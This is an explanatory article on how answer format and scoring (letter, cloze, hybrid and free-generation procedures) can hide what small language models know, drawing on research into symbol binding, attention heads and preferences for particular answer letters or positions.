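# How answer format and scoring can make small language models look incapable

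## From a question to a score

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Researchers test one by running it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers, and counting how many it gets right. People usually read the resulting percentage as a measure of knowledge or skill, but it also depends on whether the model can answer in the form the test accepts. A student who knows every answer but fills in the wrong row of the answer sheet fails for a similar reason. A *format failure* occurs when a model has the knowledge but gets a wrong score because of the form of the question or the scoring. It looks the same as ignorance if you see only the score. Small models, which have up to about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), are especially prone to format failures.

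### Tokens, probabilities and worked examples

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Evaluators can use the same probabilities to score text that the model did not write. The program feeds the model a question followed by a possible answer and looks up the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice, evaluators add their logarithms, which is equivalent, and call the sum the log-probability. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability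 of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. A log-probability closer to zero means the text is more likely. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out this calculation in full in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* and point out that it takes only one run of the model per answer, because the model produces its predictions for all positions at once.

A base model is trained only to predict text. It isn't trained to treat a question as a request, so it may well continue a bare question with another question, as on a school worksheet. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to answer requests.

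With base models, evaluators get around the problem by putting solved examples before the real question, so that the most likely continuation is an answer in the same style. This is called few-shot prompting, and "5-shot" means five examples. Evaluators have usually used three to eight examples, and sometimes more, according to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. The choice of examples matters too. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, uses five hand-picked examples per benchmark and avoids lopsided sets, such as four questions with the answer A and one with the answer B.

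Interpreting any multiple-choice score also requires the chance level, which is the average score from random guessing, or 25% with four options. On a test of 1,000 questions, random guessing scores between about 22% and 28% nineteen times out of twenty. A score of 25% does not prove that the model guessed at random, because a model that always answers B also gets 25% if each letter is correct equally often.

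### One question, four procedures

Gu and colleagues illustrate their standard with a question from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of grade-school science questions: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the correct answer is iron. The prompts below use [question] in place of the quoted question and omit the worked examples that would normally come first.

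**Letter scoring** is closest to a school exam. The model receives this:

```
Question: [question]
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The program then compares the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. It takes the most probable letter as the model's answer and marks the item correct if that letter is B. It ignores all other tokens. Suppose a model gives 60% to the word "iron", 3% to "A" and 2% to "B". If it could write freely, it would most likely write "iron", but the program marks the item wrong because "A" is more probable than "B".

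So besides knowing about the Earth's core, the model has to treat the four lines as candidate answers and recognize that the prompt calls for a letter. It also has to connect iron with the letter next to it, and that connection must outweigh any general bias towards a particular letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named the connecting step symbol binding. Larger models can get it wrong too. In one of their examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 chose A when A stood for pizza, and still chose A when they reversed the order of the options so that A stood for French beans.

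**Cloze scoring** takes the list away:

```
Question: [question]
Answer:
```

The program appends "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" separately to this prompt and computes the log-probability of each word. It marks the item correct if "iron" has the highest log-probability. The options never appear together in the prompt, so the phrase "which of the following" in the question refers to a list that isn't there.

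In this format, the model doesn't have to match letters to answers, the order of the options can't affect its choice, and the task is close to what a base model does in training. But the model has to put its probability on the test-writer's exact words. If it favours "a mixture of iron and nickel", the probability of that phrase does not all go to "iron". Longer answers also start at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the log-probability. Evaluators correct for this in various ways, such as dividing by the length of the answer. Some questions don't work in this format. As Gu and colleagues note, an option like "none of the above" is meaningless when the other options aren't shown.

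**Hybrid scoring** puts the list back but leaves out the letters. In the template of Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, the question becomes:

```
Question: [question]
- basalt
- iron
- magma
- quartz
Answer:
```

The program scores the four answer texts as in cloze scoring, and again iron has to come out highest. The model can now compare the candidates, and it can copy the wording of its choice from the prompt. Copying also takes away much of the penalty on long answers: once the first token or two have settled which option it is, Gu and colleagues observe, the remaining tokens have probabilities near one. But the model still has to use the list as a list, and its order can matter again. (The name is not standard. Biderman and colleagues call a prompt "hybrid" when it keeps the letters and the program scores the answer texts.)

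In **free generation**, which is how most people use a chatbot, the model writes a response. A second program then looks for the answer in it, a step called answer extraction. For ARC-Easy, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope tells the model, before the question and its lettered options, that the whole response must have the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]", with one of the four letters filled in. Other prompts are less strict. One in *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evals no replay*, a set of test records for an 8-billion-parameter model, invites step-by-step reasoning on hard problems and only requires the last sentence to begin "The best answer is". The extraction program typically searches for such a phrase and compares the letter after it with the answer key.

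This requires the most from the model, which must follow the instruction, match iron to B, write the letter in the prescribed form, and do so before it reaches the length limit. A response such as "The core is mostly iron" is true but contains no letter, so a strict program scores it as wrong. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the model's raw outputs, it is hard to distinguish following the format from answering correctly.

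The choice of scoring procedure is partly a matter of custom. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-probability scoring is more common for models trained only to predict text, and matching written answers is standard after further training. Sometimes the choice depends on access, since many companies offer their models over the internet without revealing the log-probabilities. A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which procedure was used. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on ARC-Challenge, the harder counterpart to ARC-Easy. Both used 25 worked examples, but the score was 60.2% with cloze scoring and 78.6% with letter scoring.

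### Two explanations for one score

Letters helped that larger model, but they greatly lower the scores of many small ones. Gu and colleagues ran two base models of about 1 billion parameters on ARC-Easy. Pythia-1B scored 24.0% with letters and 63.4% with cloze scoring, and OLMo-1B scored 25.4% and 68.3%. Anyone who saw only the letter scores would conclude that these models know no grade-school science.

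A toy model of letter scoring shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, and a crude one. For each question, suppose that the model favours one of the answers, and let *k* be the probability that the favoured answer is correct, lucky guesses included. Let *s* be the probability that the model binds the favoured answer to its letter. When binding fails, suppose that the model picks one of the *n* letters at random. A correct response can then come about in two ways, by successful binding of a correct answer (probability *s·k*) or by failed binding and a lucky letter (probability (1 − *s*)/*n*). Together:

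accuracy = *s·k* + (1 − *s*)/*n*

Take a model that favours the correct answer 70% of the time but binds it only 10% of the time, on a test with four options. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9/4 = 0.07 + 0.225, or 29.5%. Now take a model with perfect binding that favours the correct answer only 29.5% of the time, barely more than chance. Its accuracy is also 29.5%. In between lie as many other combinations as one likes:

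| Binding (*s*) | Favours the correct answer (*k*) | Letter score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 29.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 29.5% |
| 1.0 | 29.5% | 29.5% |

The reason is clearer if we rearrange the formula as accuracy − 1/*n* = *s* × (*k* − 1/*n*). The margin above chance is the product of binding (*s*) and knowledge above chance (*k* − 1/*n*), and a single score determines only that product. More questions of the same kind would make the 29.5% more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the rows of the table, which requires a second measurement, of *s* or *k*.

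The cloze score can serve as a rough value for *k*. With *k* = 0.634 for Pythia-1B and no binding at all, the formula predicts 25%, and the measured 24.0% is within the noise of a 1,000-question test. The value is only rough because cloze scoring can miss knowledge the model has, and can also reward an answer just because its wording is likely. The toy model has limitations too. Binding may fail more often on hard questions than on easy ones, and a language model that fails to bind may choose a favourite letter rather than a random one.

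Setting *s* to zero for every small model would also be wrong. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared letter and cloze scoring on ARC-Easy for eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Three models (SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B) fell to chance with letters. Four others, including the smaller Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring. Size alone doesn't predict which group a model belongs to, so a low letter score from an unfamiliar small model is ambiguous until somebody checks which group the model belongs to.

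### Small models as stand-ins

The ambiguity matters more because developers use small models, which take little compute to train, to make decisions about large ones. According to Qian and colleagues, developers usually choose training data by training a small proxy model on each candidate dataset, testing the proxies, and using the dataset whose proxy does best.

They also show how much the choice of scoring can change such a decision. They ranked six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters, identical except for their training data, under two evaluation setups, one with cloze scoring and one with letters. The two rankings were largely reversed (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be a perfect reversal), and the dataset at the top of the first was at the bottom of the second. A developer could have defended either setup, but the choice between them would have changed which data to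 buy. The setups also differed in normalisation and in how they averaged over tasks, among other things, so the reversal can't be attributed to the letters alone.

A false null result is harder to notice than a reversed ranking because nothing looks wrong. Suppose a team adds science texts to the training of the model in the first row of the table, and *k* rises from 70% to 80%. With *s* still at 0.1, the letter score rises only from 29.5% to 30.5%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 1.4 points, so the team can't distinguish the gain from noise and may well report that small models cannot learn this material or that the texts are useless. In the same way, an evaluator checking whether a small model has some dangerous piece of knowledge could be wrongly reassured that it doesn't.

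## How a model ties an answer to its letter

The toy model of letter scoring represents symbol binding with a single number, *s*. Robinson and colleagues came close to varying *s* while holding a model's knowledge roughly constant. They tested the base model GPT-3 and two models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, Codex on program code and Instruct Davinci on following instructions. Each model answered the same questions with cloze scoring and with letter scoring, after five worked examples. The questions came from OpenBookQA (school science), StoryCloze (choosing the ending of a short story) and RACE-m (reading comprehension). The cloze scores below are the best of three normalisation methods.

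| Model | Scoring | OpenBookQA | StoryCloze | RACE-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Cloze | 57.4% | 76.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-3 | Letters | 41.4% | 70.8% | 50.2% |
| Instruct Davinci | Cloze | 58.4% | 82.4% | 66.8% |
| Instruct Davinci | Letters | 77.4% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Codex | Cloze | 65.6% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Codex | Letters | 83.0% | 97.4% | 89.2% |

GPT-3 did better with cloze scoring than with letters on all three benchmarks, while its two descendants scored 13 to 23 points higher with letters. The clearest example is OpenBookQA, where the cloze score rose by 1 point from GPT-3 to Instruct Davinci and the letter score rose by 36. Learning more science should have raised both scores, so most of the gain probably came from handling the letters better.

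The cloze score can underestimate *k*, the probability that the model favours the correct answer. Instruct Davinci's cloze score was 58.4%. If that were its *k*, even perfect binding could not lift its letter score above 58.4%, but it scored 77.4%. It evidently does better when it can compare the options. Odd wording and spelling also lower cloze scores. When Robinson and colleagues randomly switched characters in the answers between upper and lower case, Codex lost an average of 12.4 points with cloze scoring and 1.3 points with letters. Across 20 benchmarks, Codex scored an average of 9.7 points higher with letters, though cloze scoring gave higher scores on four, three of which tend to have very short answers.

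It is less clear what gave Codex and Instruct Davinci the ability. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps, because programs constantly use names and list positions to stand for other things. But code alone doesn't seem to be enough. CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained further on code, was not notably better than plain GPT-2 at choosing the same answer when the options were reordered, and both were close to chance.

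### First the place in the list, then the letter

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and updates these states in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state of the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

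Lettered lists are awkward for the model because information flows only forward. In the line "B. iron", the letter comes before the answer, so the model's state at the letter B can't contain the information that iron is correct, or even that B stands for iron. The model has to work out the correct answer at a later token and then look back for its letter.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) traces when each piece of information appears. The researchers studied two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and the larger Qwen3-8B, on ARC-Easy and on a trivial test about colours. Their main tool was the probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an internal state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. Researchers fit the weights on some prompts and test them on others. If the predictions are good, the state contains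 the information in an easily readable form, although the model may not use it.

Wong and colleagues used a probe at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. The predictions were weak in the early layers and good from the middle layers on. They had fitted the probes only on science questions, but in the later layers of both models the probes also picked out the right colour every time. So the models seem to carry a signal for "this option fits" that doesn't depend on the subject.

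They then fitted probes to predict the overall winner (A, B, C or D) from the states that follow the list. In the middle layers, the winner was already readable at the line break that ends the list, before the word "Answer". In the tokens of the answer prompt, it became readable only in late layers.

There is an ambiguity here, because in an ordinary prompt the second option is always B. A probe that outputs B could be reading the letter or the place in the list. To separate them, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the answer texts where they were. The list in the question about the Earth's core might become:

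```
 C. basalt
 D. iron
 A. magma
 B. quartz
```

Iron now has the letter D but is still the second option. Wong and colleagues did not refit the probes. At the end of the list, the probes still found the correct place in the middle layers but did not find the new letter in any layer. Just before the answer, they found the new letter in the late layers but not the place. The models apparently settle on "the second option" first and convert it to a letter only when they are about to answer.

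To check whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues edited them. They took pairs of prompts in which the correct letter differed, say A in the first and B in the second, because two letters or two answer texts had changed places. While the model processed the second prompt, they replaced part of an internal state with the corresponding part from the first. They measured the result as

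effect = (edited − second) / (first − second)

where each term is the model's raw score for A, the letter that is correct in the first prompt. An effect of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the score for A went all the way back to its value in the first prompt.

The "this option fits" signal is a single number for each option. Changing it to point to the option labelled A had an effect of 0.87 in the Llama model when the letters had been swapped and 0.75 when the texts had been swapped. In Qwen3-8B the effects were 0.45 and 0.38. So the judgements on individual options influence the final letter. Editing the signal for the overall winner did almost nothing at the end of the list and worked only at the last token before the answer. This leaves a gap in the two-stage account, because the winner's position can be read early but the model may not use that copy,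 and may go back to the individual options instead.

In some edits, they copied the *whole* state at the line break after an option, from a prompt where the option's text was labeled A to one where the same text was labeled B. The effect was 1.02 in the Llama model and 0.76 in Qwen3-8B. Since only the letter differed, the state after an option must also contain information about its letter. In the late stage, the model may therefore be looking up the pairing of text and letter that it formed while reading the list.

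### The heads that fetch the letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found components that carry out the last step in a far larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, they measured how strongly each component directly raises the score of the correct letter when the model answers questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They found that 45 components accounted for 80% of the total. Of these, 32 were attention heads, of which the model has more than 5,000.

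Some heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, bring information from the text of the correct answer to the last token. The "correct letter heads" then use this information to pick out the matching letter in the list and copy it to the output. They match on roughly "the *n*th item in a list", which fits the order that Wong and colleagues found later.

Even at 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla's skill at matching an answer to its letter was partly specific to the letters A to D. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced these, the part of the mechanism that Lieberum and colleagues had isolated recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. Chinchilla also had heads that attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was correct.

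Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found that a similarly small set of components selects the letter in the open models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 7B and the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. One to three middle layers determine which letter each model will give. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, which has 32 layers, the key layer for most questions is layer 24, and a single attention head accounts for most of that layer's effect. Later layers then raise the probability of the chosen letter, with only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably affecting any of the letters.

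Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried labels that rarely occur together, such as Q, Z, R and X. Applying a model's final output step to the state from an earlier layer shows which token the model favours at that point. With these labels, OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B first favoured A, B, C and D, even though no option had those labels. The models switched to the labels in the prompt only at layer 29 of 32 in OLMo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. This did not happen with the numbers 1 to 4. The researchers think the late switch could explain why some models do poorly with unusual labels.

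### A test with the answer in the prompt

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a control task, Copying Colors from Context, to measure binding without measuring knowledge. It has the same format as the real test but trivial content. In one question, the model reads that corn is yellow and then has to give the colour of corn. The options, labelled A to D, are yellow, grey, blue and pink.

The prompt states the answer, so the model only has to find its letter. There are 105 questions, and three worked examples come before each. The wrong options are chosen at random from the ten colours in the dataset. Every question appears in 12 versions, with the correct colour in each of the four positions under each of three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). A model that always gives the same label therefore scores exactly 25%. To be strict, Wiegreffe and colleagues report each model's score on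 the set of labels where it does worst.

The first test was whether the models could copy a colour at all. Without the list of choices, every model wrote the correct colour 100% of the time. When the list was included, most models also gave the correct label with all three sets, but some did not. Those models had written "yellow" without a mistake when there was no list, so their errors must come from the format.

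Size alone does not determine whether a model passes the control task, since Qwen2.5 1.5B was among the models that did well. The task can also show when the answer format is not the main cause of low scores. Many of the models were perfect or nearly perfect on the colours but did far worse on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a benchmark about how a text continues. These models struggle with the harder benchmarks mainly because of the questions themselves, so better binding would improve their scores little.

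The clearest case of a small model failing comes from a similar test by Lieberum and colleagues. The model must choose which of four options corresponds to a fragment of text such as "concent", and one of the options is that same fragment. Chinchilla 70B did well, but the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored at chance. The smaller models did get part of the format right: they put their probability on the letters A, B, C and D, but did not favour the correct one. Their average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct letter) equalled that of a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25%. The evidence is slightly weaker than with the colours, because Lieberum and colleagues report no check that these models could write out the fragment.

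On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26% by letter and 32% by the text of the answer, so letter scoring hid a modest amount of knowledge. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 25% and 27%. It can't tie answers to their letters, but fixing that would raise its MMLU score very little, because it seems to lack most of the knowledge as well. When a model fails the control task, its low letter score is uninformative, and the model may still lack the knowledge being tested.

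Models can acquire binding suddenly. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions of the base model OLMo 7B from different points in its training on the colour task. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of about 652,000, its score rose from near chance to near 100%, while it still did poorly on harder benchmarks. At both 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the correct letter usually had the highest probability, but its lead was small. The model put nearly all its probability on the correct letter only after much more training. Letter scoring gives a small lead the same credit as a large one, but a slight preference for another letter could presumably overturn a small lead.

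### Is it size or training?

The Chinchilla results suggest that models acquire binding simply by getting larger. Research on binding outside multiple-choice tests partly supports this. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. It has to track which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding a kind of tag, called a binding ID, to their internal states. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another.

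Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping tags in LLaMA-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. When they swapped the two countries' tags, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now matched Alice with Thailand. When they also swapped the names' tags, accuracy returned to at least 97%. They found such tags in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the swaps worked more reliably in larger models.

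Models may not use these tags to answer multiple-choice questions, so a lack of tags may not explain why small models fail with letters. Feng and Steinhardt tried a version in which lettered options came before the question. LLaMA-30B couldn't do it at all. The instruction-tuned Tulu-13B could, but apparently by a different method. Its state at the end of an answer text contained the letter and the answer together, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Copying the states of just the last two tokens of each option from another prompt was enough to change which letter went with which answer, although those tokens were the same in both prompts. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' results from copying whole states.

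Later work suggests that size matters less. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on tasks similar to the one with Alice and Bob. In all of them, retrieval by place in the list worked well for the first and last items, while other mechanisms took over in the middle. Within the Qwen family, retrieval by place became more effective as size increased, but the pattern was the same in small and large models. If lettered lists behave similarly, small models should have the most trouble with options B and C, though these tasks did not test that.

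Training data can determine whether a network binds at all. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small (about 0.1 billion parameters) from scratch. The networks had to complete sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB. They then edited the internal state that should represent the pattern and counted how often the output changed to fit the other pattern. The edit should have no effect on a network that has only memorized which tokens go together.

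The edit almost never changed the output with 200 training examples, and always changed it with 100,000. The variety of the examples mattered too. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the edit worked 5% of the time in networks trained on two patterns and 95% of the time in networks trained on ten. Li and Webb found that some of the same factors determined whether binding IDs appeared in a task like the Alice and Bob one. The kind of data also made a difference in *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), where models trained only on text matched colours to shapes by counting positions, while models trained on images as well linked the two directly.

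The networks of Li and Webb had nothing else to learn, so their results show that a small network can learn binding, but not that a small language model will. The results do fit the evidence from multiple-choice tests. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller Chinchilla models failed because lettered questions are rare in training data, rather than because the task is inherently hard. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention that a later version of OLMo 7B scored higher with letters on MMLU after its developers made just 0.01% of the training data multiple-choice. Differences in training data would also explain why the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 can do better with letters than with cloze scoring on ARC-Easy, while the larger TinyLlama-1.1B scores at chance with letters.

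### Where binding can break in a small model

Researchers know much more about how binding works than about how it fails. They have mostly studied it in models that can do it, because copying a state from one prompt to another is informative only if the model answers both prompts correctly. The table lists the steps after a model has judged the options, and how strong the evidence is that models fail at each one.

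| Step | Possible break | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize that the prompt calls for a letter | The model puts its probability on words | Chinchilla 1B does not have this problem. |
| Find the letter of the favoured answer | All the letters seem equally good | Lieberum and colleagues observed this result in Chinchilla 1B and 7B. Which component is at fault is a matter of inference. |
| Adopt the labels in the prompt | The model stays with A to D | Wiegreffe and colleagues observed a late switch in Qwen2.5 1.5B, on questions it answered correctly. That the switch sometimes fails is an inference. |
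| Raise the right letter above the others | A preference for another letter wins | Wiegreffe and colleagues observed thin margins in OLMo 7B, and an early lean towards A in Qwen2.5 1.5B that later layers corrected. That thin margins cause errors in small models is an inference. |

The probes of Wong and colleagues could narrow down the cause of the second break, in which a small model can write the colour but can't give its letter. If a probe at the end of the list detects the correct option's position, the model has chosen an option but fails to look up its letter. If the probe detects nothing, the list has probably disrupted the choice. Wong and colleagues tested only two models, and neither fails in this way.

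Some direct evidence from small models shows that a preference for one letter can override the answer. Without worked examples, GPT-2 models tend to answer A. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao traced this tendency in 2024 to particular vectors among the model's parameters and found that changing a single one could reduce it substantially.

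## Preferences for a letter or a position

Letter scoring always produces an answer, even when a model cannot tell which letter belongs to which option, because the program counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. In that case, the choice often comes from a position preference, a tendency to choose a certain letter or place in the list regardless of the option there.

As a rough picture, suppose that the model's raw score for each letter has two parts:

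score of a letter = preference for the letter + evidence for the option beside it

The second part, the evidence for each option, comes from binding. If binding fails completely, the evidence is the same for every letter, so the preference decides every answer. If binding is weak, the preference can still outweigh the evidence. Suppose the preference adds 2 to the score for A, and the evidence adds 1 to the score for C, the correct option. The model answers A, even though its scores contain information about the right answer.

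A model that answers A to every question on a four-option test scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, 100% if they are always listed first, and 0% if they are always listed last. The toy model's assumption that the letter is random therefore still gives the right average when the answer key is balanced.

Real models show milder versions of this. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the correct answers in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when they were all at D.

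### Models that answer A

The GPT-2 models have an extreme preference for answer A. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, tested all four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, without worked examples and only on questions where A was wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the models still chose A 55%, 92%, 98% and 70% of the time, from smallest to largest.

One of Li and Gao's tasks shows that a preference for option A can hide a real skill. GPT-2 models are good at completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Li and Gao turned such sentences into questions with two lettered options and made the wrong name option A. The 0.8-billion-parameter model then chose A every time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose it 86% of the time.

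The vectors that Li and Gao found behind the preference mostly promote ordinary words. One in the 0.8-billion-parameter model raises the probability of "A" and "An", so part of the preference may come from the letter's everyday use as an article. Editing the vectors made the models answer correctly more often. But A was wrong in every test question, so anything that suppressed A would have helped. The gain therefore doesn't show that the models can bind letters to answers.

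In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested 26 open models. Most had 6 to 7 billion parameters, and only four had about 3 billion or fewer. Each question asked whether a statement was true, and the options were Yes, No, Unsure / Depends and Prefer not to answer. "Yes" was correct for only about 5% of the statements. With letter scoring, 17 models answered mostly or only A, and two answered mostly D.

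In 17 of the 26 models, the four letters together also had a probability of practically zero, so the program was ranking letters these models would hardly ever have written. Five other models gave the letters noticeable probability but still almost always chose A.

In this test A always stood for "Yes", so repeated As could also come from a tendency to agree. Khatun and Brown shuffled the options to tell the two explanations apart. Of the 19 models that favoured one letter, 15 gave answers that depended on the order, but four kept choosing "Yes" wherever it appeared. One of these four, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT-IML, could evidently match "Yes" to its letter. Its wrong answers came from answering "Yes" to false statements, which a different format would not obviously fix.

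### Is it the letter or the place?

In an ordinary prompt, A is always the first option, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer from A through to D, which reveals a preference but can't show which kind it is. Shuffling the letters can distinguish them. In the previous section's list, "C. basalt, D. iron, A. magma, B. quartz", a model that prefers the letter A picks magma, and one that prefers the first position picks basalt. Another test is to remove the letters, which leaves only a preference for a position.

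Zheng and colleagues tried both shuffling and removing the answer letters on 20 larger models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by correct answer (A, B, C or D), computed the accuracy for each group, and took the standard deviation of the four results. This should be near zero for a model without a preference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the preference is mainly for letters, while preferences for positions are irregular. In Llama 2 13B, for example, removing the letters increased the standard deviation from 7.5 to 9.6.

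This conclusion is uncertain because removing the letters also changes the scoring. The program now has to compare answer texts, so the drop may not be due to the letters alone. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test, but the results varied too widely between models to be conclusive. When the options were labeled with rare symbols that have no natural order, the models still preferred some symbols to others. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, the preference depended mainly on an option's position and less on its letter.

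Letter and position preferences are both plausible if models first select a place in the list and then convert it to a letter, because a preference could enter at either step. In GPT-2, the vectors that promote "A" are direct evidence of a letter preference. It is still unclear which preference most other small models have.

### Measurements on current small models

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks, presenting each question with its answer options in eight different orders. The smaller model chose D 40% of the time, and the larger chose A 29% of the time, where an even spread would be 25%. These preferences are mild compared with GPT-2's. Even so, reordering the options changed the smaller model's answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the larger model's on 55%.

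A preference this mild can still move a benchmark score a long way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct MMLU answers at each letter in turn and compared the best and worst results:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 56.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 6.2 points | 5.0 points |
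| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |

The 56.9 points are surprising because worked examples are supposed to help. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in the examples may have been unevenly spread across the letters. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) shows that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can exploit such a pattern. The researchers made up questions and options from random words and declared one option correct. When the correct option had the same letter in the examples and in the test question, some models scored above 95%.

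Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for Qwen3-1.7B in English, but even with it, the model had gaps of about 20 points on Chinese, Japanese and Spanish translations of MMLU.

### Counting how often the answer changes

Robinson and colleagues proposed a measure of consistency that needs no answer key, the *proportion of plurality agreement*. A question with *n* options has *n*! possible orders, or 24 for four options. The evaluator asks the question in every order and finds the option that the model chose most often. The measure is

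agreement = (orders in which the model chose that option) / *n*!

averaged over all questions. If a model chooses iron in 18 of the 24 orders, the agreement for that question is 75%.

Robinson and colleagues give a baseline of 1/*n*, or 25% here, which is also the lowest possible score. A model that always answers A scores exactly 25%, because each option appears at A in 6 of the 24 orders. A model that picked at random would score about 35%, because some option usually comes up more than six times in 24 random picks. A score very close to 25% therefore suggests that the model is choosing a fixed letter or position rather than guessing at random.

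On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 and Instruct Curie (a smaller relative of Instruct Davinci) both had agreement scores close to 25%. Codex and Instruct Davinci scored far higher, and GPT-3 scored roughly half as high as those two. Jurassic-1 Jumbo did worse than GPT-3 although it is slightly larger, with 178 billion parameters. Worked examples raised the models' agreement scores. High agreement doesn't imply knowledge, because a model that chose basalt in all 24 orders would score 100% whether or not basalt was correct.

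A model can also change its answers often without leaning much towards any letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate these two things. They use only the *n* cyclic orders, in which the options rotate through the list so that each stands at each letter once. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The *positional skew* measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. A question with a stable answer contributes exactly one answer to every letter, so only the changing ones can make the totals uneven. It follows that

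unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

where unevenness and skew are both standard deviations of the letters' shares. Ok and colleagues computed the two factors for 41 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew reflected the model's preference for particular letters.

### Three ways to correct for a preference

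**Averaging over orders.** The program asks the same question with the options in several orders, matches each letter's probability to the option it labelled, and averages the probabilities for each option. If each option appears under each letter equally often, all options receive the same total preference, so differences between their averages reflect the evidence for each option. Using all orders takes 24 runs of the model for four options and 120 for five. Using only the cyclic orders achieves the same balance with four or five runs.

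Cyclic averaging raised MMLU accuracy by an average of 4.9 points across the 20 larger models that Zheng and colleagues tested. Khan and colleagues measured gains of 5.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B across four benchmarks. Averaging over only two of the four answer orders gave gains of 3.5 and 3.2 points, respectively.

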